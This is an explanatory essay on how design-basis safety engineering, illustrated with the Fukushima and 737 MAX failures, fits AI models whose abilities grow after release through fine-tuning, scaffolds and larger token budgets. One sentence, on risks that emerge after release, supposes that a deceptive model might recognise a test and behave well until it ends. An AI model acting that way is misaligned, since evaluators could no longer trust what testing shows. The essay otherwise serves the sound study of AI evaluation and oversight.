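# Safety without a design basis: AI models whose abilities are discovered after deployment

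## What is a design basis, and what does it let engineers claim?

A design basis is the set of functions, limits and worst-case events that engineers have designed a system to handle and shown that it can handle. The term is used in nuclear power, though aircraft builders work in much the same way. Engineers settle the design basis before the system runs, and regulators license the system against it. AI developers instead train a model, test it to find out what it can do, and then release it. Users sometimes discover abilities that no test had shown, and the model's answers vary from one run to the next. Whether safety methods from physical engineering can work for such a model depends on how much they rely on a design basis.

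*§ 50.2 Definitions*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), defines a nuclear plant's design bases as the information that identifies "the specific functions to be performed by a structure, system, or component" and the values that engineers choose for controlling parameters as "reference bounds for design". A controlling parameter is a quantity, such as a flow or a pressure, on which the function depends. Its value can come from accepted engineering practice, or from calculations and experiments on the effects of a postulated accident.

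The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the US nuclear industry's trade body, applies this definition to several systems in *Guidance and Examples for Identifying 10 CFR 50.2 Design Bases* (2000). One of them is auxiliary feedwater. A pressurised-water reactor transfers its heat to water in large vessels called steam generators. Its fuel keeps producing heat from radioactive decay after shutdown, so the steam generators still need water if the main pumps that feed them stop. The function of auxiliary feedwater is to supply that water. Its controlling parameters include a minimum volume of stored water and a minimum flow, which must arrive within a set number of seconds and against a stated maximum pressure. NEI leaves the numbers blank for each plant to fill in.

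Much engineering information falls outside the design basis. Suppose inspectors find that the auxiliary feedwater piping does not meet its design pressure under the engineering code. On NEI's reading, the system is still within its design basis unless the piping is so degraded that the system can no longer remove the heat as the safety analysis assumes. A pressure shortfall in the containment building, however, puts the building outside its design basis, because its ability to hold radioactivity in depends directly on the pressure it can bear.

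### Design basis events

The chosen values have to hold during design basis events, which are postulated events that the system must withstand. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* includes ordinary disturbances, such as a turbine trip, along with accidents and natural phenomena. The NRC's usual example of an accident is a complete break of the largest pipe that carries reactor coolant. *Accidents and Transients*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, lists other accidents, among them the ejection of a control rod and the sudden seizure of the largest coolant pump. For earthquakes and tornadoes, engineers use the most severe case they can reasonably predict for the site.

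The method is attractive because a few justified worst cases can bound an infinite set of possible circumstances, according to *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025). (Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby, of SRI International, specialize in the assurance of critical systems.) For example, a sea wall that holds back the largest credible flood will also hold back smaller ones. This reasoning works because floods can be ranked by height, and engineers know that higher floods are more dangerous.

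Someone has to decide which accidents are "credible" enough to design for. NRC's *Beyond design-basis accidents* covers the others, accident sequences that are possible but that designers did not fully consider because they judged them too unlikely. Analysts still study these sequences to learn how much the design can take. A list of design basis events therefore depends on judgements of likelihood, some of which have proved badly wrong. These judgements are easy to miss because the list gives no probabilities. The NRC glossary describes the probabilities behind the selection as implied and unquantified.

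### Eight steps, from environment to assurance case

A design basis is one product of a longer process. Bloomfield and Rushby reduce the traditional engineering of critical systems to eight steps, which look like this for auxiliary feedwater:

1. Environment. Engineers describe the world around the system: the reactor and steam generators, the main pumps, the electricity supply, the operators, the local earthquakes and weather, and the ways in which sensors fail.
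2. System requirements. They state what the system must do in that world and leave out how. On loss of main feedwater, it must send the steam generators enough water to carry off the reactor's remaining heat.
3. Hazard analysis. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, and engineers search for hazards in the environment and the requirements together. One example: the plant loses its electricity, which stops the main pumps and would also stop any electric pumps in reserve.
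4. Safety requirements. They turn the hazards into constraints and tolerable failure rates. In NEI's example the system must remove heat for a set number of hours without mains-type (AC) power, and must still do its job after any single failure.
5. Requirements validation. They check that these constraints eliminate or mitigate all the hazards, including any that the remedies bring with them. Cold water, for instance, can also arrive in excess, and NEI's example has a maximum flow as well as a minimum. The work goes round again until it settles.
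6. System specification. Now they say how the system will work. NEI's version has two pumps with electric motors and one that a steam turbine drives, in two separate and independent trains of equipment.
7. Implementation and verification. They build the system and establish, through review, analysis and testing, that it satisfies the specification and the safety requirements.
8. Assurance case. They assemble the argument and evidence that all of this is sufficient, and the regulator uses it to decide whether the plant may operate.

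Failures tend to start in the earlier steps. Software can conform to its specification and still be dangerous if the specification omits a hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification (step 7), even though the industry relies mainly on code review, static analysis and testing. They trace all modern aircraft failures to requirements validation, often because of faults in steps 1 to 4. Their example is the two fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the flight-control software MCAS, whose designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor.

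At the end of the process, engineers can claim that a given function will be available in events up to the stated severity, provided the plant is built and run as documented. Bloomfield and Rushby split this claim into two judgements. The first is how safe the system is, for example a probability of failure below 10⁻⁹ per hour, sustained for 20 hours. The second is how far to trust that figure. An assessor with 95% confidence expects to be wrong one time in twenty. Both safety and confidence have to rise with the harm at stake, and Bloomfield and Rushby insist that applying everyday methods with more effort will not raise a system from ordinary to critical reliability.

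### Hazards, failure rates and envelopes

The hazard inventory is the documented list that comes out of step 3, and engineers keep it up to date afterwards. One common way to fill it is a failure modes and effects analysis, in which they go through the parts and ask of each how it could fail and what would follow. A failure mode is the manner in which a part fails to do its job, such as a pump that does not start. The failure mechanism is the fault behind it. A row for one of the electric pumps might read:

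| Part | Failure mode | Mechanism | Effect on the system | Effect on the plant | Provision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor-driven auxiliary feedwater pump | Fails to start on demand | Short circuit in the motor winding | This pump delivers no water | None, if the other pumps deliver enough; otherwise the reactor's remaining heat builds up | Separate second train; turbine-driven pump; periodic test runs |

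Anyone who knows what the part is for can fill in such a row. According to the NRC glossary, analysts in reactor risk assessment generally reserve this technique for new designs without an operating history, where it helps them find the events that could start an accident.

A failure rate adds how often. To get from the rates of parts to the rate of a whole system, engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram that starts from one undesired event and works down through the combinations of failures that could cause it. They stop at parts for which they have data. Take "no auxiliary feedwater on demand" as the top event, with two branches that must both occur: the motor-driven pumps deliver nothing, and the turbine-driven pump delivers nothing. With invented figures of 0.01 and 0.03 per demand, and independent failures, the top event has a probability of

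0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003,

or three in 10,000 demands. If main feedwater fails once every two years, the plant should lose both supplies about once in 6,700 years.

The multiplication is valid only if the branches fail independently. Suppose both draw on the same tank, and the tank is unavailable on one demand in a thousand. The total then rises to about 0.0013, more than four times the first answer, and no improvement to the pumps will bring it below 0.001. Engineers know to include the tank in the calculation because they have a drawing of the pipes. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that developers likewise cannot simply assume that duplicate software components fail independently.

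An envelope is the range of conditions and actions within which engineers have shown a system to be safe. For reactors, it has legal force. Under eCFR's *§ 50.36 Technical specifications*, each licence sets safety limits on important process variables. If the plant exceeds one, the operator must shut the reactor down and may not restart it until the NRC agrees. Automatic devices must be set to correct the situation before the plant reaches a limit.

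The limits come directly from the safety analysis. In an NRC example, the analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure), so the licence limit is also 1,325 psig. Pressurised-water reactors run at higher pressures. Salem Study System's *TS 2.0 — Safety Limits and LSSS*, an unofficial draft study guide, gives a coolant pressure limit of 2,735 psig and a joint limit on power, pressure and temperature. A plant that breaches either limit while at power has one hour to reach hot standby. Loss of feedwater can push the pressure towards its limit, because coolant that cannot shed its heat expands. If engineers set the automatic shutdown at 2,400 psig (an invented figure), the remaining 335 psi has to cover instrument error and any further rise before the shutdown takes effect.

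The envelope is useful largely because operators can keep a system safe without knowing in detail what happens inside it. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity are enough to protect a reactor core, without detailed sensing inside it. A relatively simple external device, called a guard, can monitor those measurements and act on them.

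### What the tools take for granted

All of this assumes that engineers know the plant's configuration. The pump's row describes one pump in one place, and the 0.01 figure applies to pumps of that type, maintained that way. Bloomfield and Rushby treat configuration management as a minimum for trust in any system, because without it nobody can tell which system the evidence is about. An operator who alters the plant has to check that the old evidence still applies.

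Engineers also need a stated use, because hazards lie in the environment and a component on its own has no definite list of them. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that this is why the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but not software by itself. It assesses software as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft.

Engineers test a pump at several pressures and rely on physics for the values in between, where they have good reason to expect no surprises. The same understanding lets them identify the worst flood or pipe break. Without it, engineers would learn from a hundred successful tests only about those hundred conditions and, at best, about others sampled in the same way.

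### Where a language model fits

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Developers train it on vast amounts of text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and adjust the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. They have to test the model to find out what abilities it has gained, because they did not program them individually. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more selective set of material, such as good answers to questions, and it usually costs far less than the original training. Developers then release the model as an online service or publish its weights, which lets other people fine-tune it further.

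To produce an answer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software around it then typically picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, a process called sampling. If an answer has a 90% chance of opening with "yes" and a 10% chance of opening with "no", about one run in ten will open with "no", and all the later tokens depend on that choice. Many models also run inside a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools such as a web browser, stores notes for it, lets it try again after an error, or runs several copies together. The same set of weights can therefore be used in many different systems.

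Bloomfield and Rushby find difficulties at seven of the eight steps. They find steps 6 and 7, specification and verification, difficult for AI systems in general because engineers lack strong knowledge of how a learned system operates in any particular instance. Random testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) treat the system as a closed box, and they judge that this gives very low confidence. Foundation models, which developers train for use as components in a wide range of applications, also have difficulties at steps 1 to 5. Their developers do not know the environment or the surrounding safeguards, so they cannot complete the hazard analysis, and Bloomfield and Rushby assign that work to whoever builds the application. The eighth step, the assurance case, has to draw its evidence from the other seven.

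Bloomfield and Rushby call themselves outsiders to AI and argue from experience in other industries, without measurements of models. But their concern about design basis events does not depend on how well any one model performs. Events can vary along many dimensions, and it may be hard to list a set that covers them adequately for AI applications. There is no obvious measure, like the height of a flood, for ranking everything that users might ask a model to do. Bloomfield and Rushby instead propose that developers take representative applications through the full eight steps. This would give developers a hazard analysis for each of those applications, but users of a general-purpose model can also use it for others.

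## How does a model come to do more after release than it did in testing?

Users sometimes get a general-purpose model to do things after release that it failed at in testing, or that nobody had tried. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, call this the unexpected capabilities problem: dangerous abilities can arise unpredictably and go unnoticed, both during development and after release. As developers train models with more computation and data, average error falls smoothly, but some abilities, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have improved quite suddenly. Other researchers dispute how real these jumps are. There are also far more possible tasks than testers can try, and people keep modifying models after release, which can produce further jumps in ability.

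Anderljung and colleagues, who included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, expected this risk from later models. The models of 2023 did not seem to them to have abilities that threatened public safety. Their conclusion for regulators, which still applies to newer models, was that rules for a few sensitive sectors, such as policing or critical infrastructure, can miss an ability that nobody knows about, because nobody can say in advance who will use it.

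*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the risks that emerge after release by their source. Some exist at release, but the developer's assessment misses them because assessment methods are immature, or because the harms take time to develop or appear only when the model interacts with hostile users or other systems. A deceptive model might also recognise a test and behave well until it was over. Other risks arise because somebody improves the deployed model. Researchers may find a new way to build on it, or the developer may ship small updates without assessing each one. These changes can come quickly, whereas a new base model takes months to build.

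That division suits O'Brien and colleagues, who want developers to plan how they would restrict or withdraw a model after an incident. It is too coarse for working out what a test before release could have found, so it helps to separate four cases.

### Four ways to exceed the test results

A model may be released with an ability that no one has found yet. Language models solve more problems when prompted to reason step by step, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Anderljung and colleagues count it among the techniques that users discovered in models already on the market. The technique makes answers longer but doesn't change the model's weights. A developer could have detected this ability by adding one sentence to the prompt, but it would have had to think of that sentence among all the others it might have tried. Faults can stay hidden in the same way. Years after GPT-3's release,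 a user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction.

Fine-tuning can add an ability. For example, researchers have further trained an existing language model on a labelled collection of propaganda techniques so that it learned to detect them. A developer can detect such gains only for the kinds of fine-tuning it tries itself, but customers who fine-tune through an online service bring their own data, and anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public. It is often hard to tell how much of the ability was new. If a very small amount of further training produces a large improvement, the original model probably already had much of what it needed.

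A model has some abilities only when it is combined with tools and a scaffold. In 2023 a group of chemists connected several copies of GPT-4 to web search, hardware manuals and a liquid-handling robot. Given a single instruction to synthesise ibuprofen, the system looked up the chemistry, planned the procedure and wrote the code to control the robot. GPT-4 alone can describe a synthesis but cannot carry it out. The developer could have tested the model with the tools and scaffolds that existed at release, but not with those that people built later. METR (2024), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, points out that later improvements can come from the developer, between two evaluations, or from outsiders, particularly if they steal the weights. It therefore suggests leaving a safety margin.

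A model can also become dangerous because its surroundings change. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises the number of prompts a customer may send per hour. Users had already built software that lets the model work through long tasks on its own, but the old limit stopped it several minutes into each hour. The new limit makes the software practical, start-ups sell it widely, and journalists discover that opposition forces are using it to destabilise a small country's government. The model still answers each prompt as it did before. The company could have foreseen some of this, since it changed the limit itself, but only by testing the model inside that software at the new limit. It would have had much less chance of detecting a change it did not make, such as the job losses O'Brien and colleagues mention, which leave critical industries more vulnerable.

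### Compute-equivalent gain

Changes to a model or its scaffold raise scores on different tests, and the scores have no common unit. Ten points on a mathematics test may represent a larger improvement than ten points on a quiz. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore asked how much extra training computation would have produced the same improvement. They call the answer the compute-equivalent gain and define it in four steps:

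1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with an amount of computation C, and measure its performance p on a task.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same C and then given the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the amount of computation that would reach p* by training alone.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

A gain of 5 means that, on this task, the enhanced model performs like one trained with five times the computation. Toolformer gives a worked example. It is a model that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. Training it took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations, against about 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3. Toolformer nevertheless scored higher than GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, so training alone would have needed at least as much computation as GPT-3:

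C′/C > (3.1 × 10²³) / (1.5 × 10²²) ≈ 20.

The result is a lower bound, because Toolformer did better than GPT-3 and nobody had trained a larger model that exactly matched Toolformer's performance. It is also rough, since the two models come from different model families and the relation between computation and performance varies by family.

Davidson and colleagues reviewed enhancements of five types. These are some of their estimates, all for models of 2023 or earlier:

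| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates; none on translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | About 10 times higher |
| Scaffolding | LATS, which searches through possible actions and learns from failed ones | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times higher |
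| Choice among solutions | A second model rates 100 candidate answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science and engineering benchmarks; over 67 on mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. Some worked better together. When researchers combined the cleaned text with a vote among many answers, the gain on two mathematics benchmarks exceeded 2,000.

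Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the computation that trained GPT-4, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. Many more people can therefore afford to improve a leading model than to train one. The higher running costs matter less to someone who needs an ability only once.

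The review includes no new experiments, relies on figures from other papers and often gives only lower bounds. The researchers express little confidence in any single estimate, though they consider the estimates informative together. Chain-of-thought prompting produced smaller gains in newer models than in the original ones. Compute-equivalent gain also has no meaning when the unaided model cannot do the task at all, as with the chemistry robot, so it cannot measure entirely new abilities, which may be the most worrying kind.

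In 2025, *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, applied the measure to a newer technique: training models to work through a problem at length before they answer. It put the gain from this training between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10. That is comparable to the gains from many earlier enhancements, but it may apply to a wider range of tasks.

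### One model under two harnesses

More recent measurements keep a model's weights fixed and change what surrounds it. The most striking come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the goal and the rules by trial and error. People can solve all of the games, and a model's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with them. Testers run the model inside a scaffold called a harness.

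OpenAI retested its model GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 because it found the model's low scores puzzling. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two features of the official harness that lowered the model's scores. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI switched to two settings it already used in its own products, which kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped material with summaries, a method called compaction. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

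Those figures came from the model's developer, but the benchmark's organisers soon measured a similar effect. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two results for a newer OpenAI model. Astra scored 62.7% under the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% under the Provider Adapter, which preserves its hidden reasoning and uses compaction. The higher score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

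The two best scores came from different settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter. At "none", it scored 35.2% and 96.7%. Retaining past work therefore mattered more here than extra reasoning at each step.

ARC Prize reports both because the Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model does with the features its developer designed for it. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% using the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% using the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, so the new model accounts for about 55 points of the difference and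 the change of harness for the remaining 37.

OpenAI could have detected the gain by testing the model as it sold it, because it already knew how its products handled memory. An outside evaluator with only the generic harness would have recorded 62.7% for a model that scores close to 100% in a different harness. The games are harmless and have fixed rules, so the result does not show how large the gap would be on a dangerous task.

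### How performance grows with the token budget

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens a model may use on one attempt, because tokens cost money. This token budget covers the text the model reads, its reasoning and its answers. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied what happens when the limit rises. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, they tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Their deliberately simple scaffold summarised earlier work when the record became too long and let the model submit new answers repeatedly. On the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, half of the attempts included feedback on whether each answer was right.

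| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget tested | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (work on a computer's command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
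| HealthBench (clinical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Performance on the software benchmarks improved little because their usual budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts from a lower budget and reports that performance on these benchmarks improved by about 25% when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the usual budget, even though that budget was small.

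Models varied widely around the two largest averages, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. McFadyen and colleagues also counted a task as solved if any submitted answer was correct. A user who must choose one answer would do worse, and on most benchmarks the solve rate fell when the researchers counted only the first or the last submission. This matters less for computer hacking, where an attacker can usually see whether an attempt has worked.

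The token budget also made a large difference in hacking. All ten models that AISI ran on its set of short cybersecurity tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. Models solved about 8% of these tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens. AISI also runs a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

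AISI expresses the same effect as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model has an 80% chance of completing. One recent model's horizon on cybersecurity tasks was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million. For the most capable models, the horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. A model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute and millions on one that takes an hour, and it would use billions on a week's work. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first.

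AISI knew that its earlier figures were too low. In May 2026 it explained that it had kept the limit of 2.5 million tokens because success rates without the limit were too high to calculate a time horizon. The limit kept the models comparable but understated what each could do. The understatement tends to grow, since newer models make better use of large token budgets than older ones.

An ability that appears only at a large token budget was present at release, and the developer could have found it by paying for longer runs. If performance is still rising when the tokens run out, evaluators know that the score is a lower bound, a warning they do not get with undiscovered prompts. If performance has levelled off, the score may still be a lower bound, because the same model may improve again in a better scaffold. Cheaper tokens will also let more users afford large budgets, without any change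 to the model.

### Older models in newer scaffolds

If scaffolds keep improving, a model might gain abilities for years after its release. Few studies follow one model over time, but several have put existing models into different scaffolds. *AgentSynth* (2025) tested models on everyday computer tasks, both alone and in a scaffold called Agent S3, which adds planning and checks on each step. Two of the older models, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, succeeded about twice as often on the easiest level when they used the scaffold. The hardest level remained difficult for every model, even with the scaffold.

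*ReCreate* (2026) compares five scaffolds running GPT-4o on 300 software problems. The best scaffold solved 147, while the five together solved 184. A developer who tested only with the best one would have missed 37 problems that the same model could solve. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a similar result for CORE-Bench, where models reproduce the findings of scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 each solved every task with at least one scaffold, though not necessarily the same one for every task. The scaffolds also changed how the models worked. Opus 4.5 looked at images in 3% of cases with one scaffold and 62% with another.

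Part of these combined totals may be luck. A model's answers vary from run to run, so five attempts in the same scaffold would also solve more problems than one. Comparing average scores avoids this problem. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) did this on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general-purpose assistants. The choice of scaffold changed the accuracy of one Claude Opus model by up to 28 percentage points. On the harder questions, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds, although Starace had registered a prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold.

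Other comparisons found little or no effect on success. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared two commercial coding scaffolds with METR's general-purpose ones. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code did better than ReAct, a very simple loop of actions and results, in 50.7% of statistical resamplings, which is no better than chance. With GPT-5, Codex did better than Triframe, which compares several possible actions before each step, in only 14.5%. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* likewise found that a given model's success rate differed by no more than 8 points between coding scaffolds, although some scaffolds used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others.

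Studies disagree about how much scaffolds help partly because they use different baselines. A scaffold makes a large difference compared with a bare model or a harness that deletes the model's reasoning, and a small one compared with a setup that already works well. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who analysed 18 models on a public leaderboard, note that many scaffolds in their results would look far better against a baseline without tools. They also found that the same scaffold can help some models and hinder others. Their analysis is preliminary, but it suggests that a developer cannot choose the best scaffold once and use it for every later model.

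### How general are the gains?

Extra training computation tends to improve a model across many tasks. Davidson and colleagues found that enhancements are often much narrower. For example, Toolformer did not improve at translation even though one of its tools was a translator. Fine-tuning can be just as specific. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) examines coding models that developers had fine-tuned to work in a scaffold called SWE-agent. The fine-tuned models were better than the originals at writing a missing piece of a program inside the scaffold, but the larger fine-tuned model was no better than its original outside it.

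Scaffolds often change which tasks a model solves without making it better overall. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how similarly the same models rank under different scaffolds. Agreement was high on CORE-Bench Hard, at 0.85, and low on a web-browsing benchmark, at 0.15, though the second figure is very uncertain. On the browsing tasks, changing only the scaffold could put a different model at the top.

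Larger token budgets and training in reasoning seem to help on a wider range of tasks, but not on all of them. AISI finds the largest gains from extra tokens where a model can check its own work, such as by running a program or trying an attack, and expects smaller gains where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy. This would explain why the clinical conversations showed almost no gain while the hacking tasks showed a large one.

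A narrow gain can still be dangerous. Davidson and colleagues distinguish enhancements that make a model more capable in general, and so also better at writing phishing emails, from those that add one hazardous skill, such as operating chemical synthesis equipment. An average over many benchmarks may barely change when a model gains one such skill. A developer who sees no improvement on HealthBench has also learned very little about how much better the model could become at breaking into a network.

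## Has any physical system had a truly fixed design basis?

Reactors and aircraft can also differ from what their builders assumed. Engineers revise designs after assessing their safety, as happened before two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019. Even when a plant stays the same, estimates of the hazards it faces can rise with each recalculation, as they did before the meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011.

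### Fukushima Daiichi

The designers based the plant's design basis for flooding on a single event, a tsunami that crossed the Pacific after an earthquake in Chile in 1960. They adopted the height it reached at Onahama, a port in the same prefecture as the plant, which was 3.1 metres above sea level. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) 2015 report on the accident, the designers took the lack of records of tsunamis at the site and of earthquakes in the sea nearby as support for this low figure. Common international practice was to increase the largest recorded earthquake and assume that it would strike as close to the site as possible, but the designers of Units 1 and 2 did not add this margin.

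Later estimates were higher:

| Source of the figure | Height |
|---|---|
| Original design basis | 3.1 m |
| Tsunami height that the seawalls could hold back | 5.5 m |
| Operator's revised estimate, 2009 | 6.1 m |
| Operator's trial calculation, 2007–2009 | About 15 m |
| Largest wave, 11 March 2011 | 14–15 m |

The last two figures are run-up heights, measured where the water reaches furthest inland.

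TEPCO, the operator, obtained the 6.1 metres with the Japanese industry's agreed method, which assumed that no earthquake along the ocean trench directly off the plant would cause a tsunami. For the trial calculation, TEPCO used a government earthquake research body's model, which dropped this assumption. The calculation assumed a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off the Fukushima coast, far weaker than the magnitude 9.0 that followed. It arrived at the right wave height without assuming a magnitude 9 earthquake, which Japanese scientists did not consider credible there.

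TEPCO and the regulator decided that the result needed further study. The utilities asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to review the models, and the review was still under way in March 2011. TEPCO took no interim measures against a 15-metre wave, and the regulator did not demand any. TEPCO had raised some pump motors in response to the 6.1-metre estimate but had done nothing to keep water away from the emergency generators. Floods at other plants had also given warning of the danger, at two reactors at Le Blayais in France in 1999 and at seawater pumps at Madras in India in 2004.

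The earthquake itself did little harm to the plant's safety equipment. The three running reactors shut down automatically, and the emergency diesel generators started when the power lines failed. The ground shook harder than the design had assumed, but the IAEA found no sign that this caused notable damage. The plant withstood the shaking because Japanese engineers had left generous margins for earthquakes, but they had left no comparable margin for floods.

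The first wave arrived about 40 minutes later, and the seawalls held it back. The second came ten minutes after that and flooded the site. It destroyed the seawater pumps on the shore, which cooled ten of the thirteen emergency generators. The other three were air-cooled. Two of them appeared undamaged, but the water had reached their electrical equipment in a basement, so only one generator, at Unit 6, still supplied power. Units 1 to 5 lost all AC power.

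The plant had batteries to cover such a loss for eight hours. The flood also reached the batteries or their connections, and Units 1, 2 and 4 lost battery power within 10 to 15 minutes. Operators at Units 1 and 2 could no longer read the pressure or the water level in their reactors, and they had no procedure for losing both kinds of power. The fuel in Units 1, 2 and 3 melted.

The design relied on several levels of protection, each meant to compensate if the one before it failed. There was equipment for normal operation, equipment to bring the plant back after a disturbance, and safety systems for accidents. The flood disabled equipment at all three levels at once. An engineer tracing pipes and cables could not have found the shared cause, which was that water could reach the pumps, generators and batteries.

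### The Boeing 737 MAX

MCAS is software that pushes the nose of a 737 MAX down when its angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, becomes too high. It does this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. In late 2012 Boeing assessed what would happen if MCAS moved the stabilizer when it shouldn't. The Indonesian investigators' report on the first crash, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), gives the fullest account.

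At that time MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing tested the hazard with pilots in a simulator and rated it "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) scale. The rating relied on Boeing's assumptions that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement, counter it with the ordinary controls and act immediately to relieve the extra force on them.

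In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where the aircraft had handled poorly close to a stall. MCAS's new movement limit was 2.5 degrees at low speed, about four times the old limit, and 0.65 degrees at high speed. When Boeing reassessed the hazard, its pilots tried the larger movement at low speed in the simulator and rated it "minor". Boeing kept the overall rating of "major" because the high-speed case had always been more severe and its limit had hardly changed.

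That reasoning is consistent, but Boeing's test setup was weak in both 2012 and 2016. Its engineers moved the simulated stabilizer directly and watched how pilots responded, without simulating possible causes such as a false reading from an angle-of-attack sensor. Such a reading also makes the control column shake to warn of a stall and sets off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The pilots in the accidents therefore faced several confusing problems instead of the one clear problem tested in the simulator.

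The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one per flight, alternating between them. The US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* attributes this partly to the hazard rating, which was too low to require a second sensor. AirInsight quotes a similar conclusion from the Indonesian report, that a rating of "major" did not oblige Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously. Because the hazard was underestimated, Boeing did less of the analysis that might have exposed the mistake.

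In December 2015 an engineer asked by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. When a colleague asked in June 2016 what would happen with faulty sensor data, another engineer wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Participants in a meeting a week later concluded that other systems would react to such a failure and that no redesign was needed. Boeing also had a test result in which a pilot who took more than 10 seconds to respond found the outcome catastrophic. According to the House Transportation Committee, Boeing never gave this result to the FAA. The committee also cites a CNN count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of these sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment.

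Boeing had already used a safer version of MCAS on a military tanker. That version took data from at least two sensors and moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and a pilot could cancel it by pulling back on the stick. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times because of data from one faulty sensor, and 189 people died. A similar failure on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 killed 157 people the following March.

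Boeing documented the redesign in its own requirements and says it told the FAA about it many times. But an international review found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans, or some of the accompanying safety documents, to describe the expansion to low speeds. On the day Boeing's managers approved the change, its chief technical pilot asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about it either.

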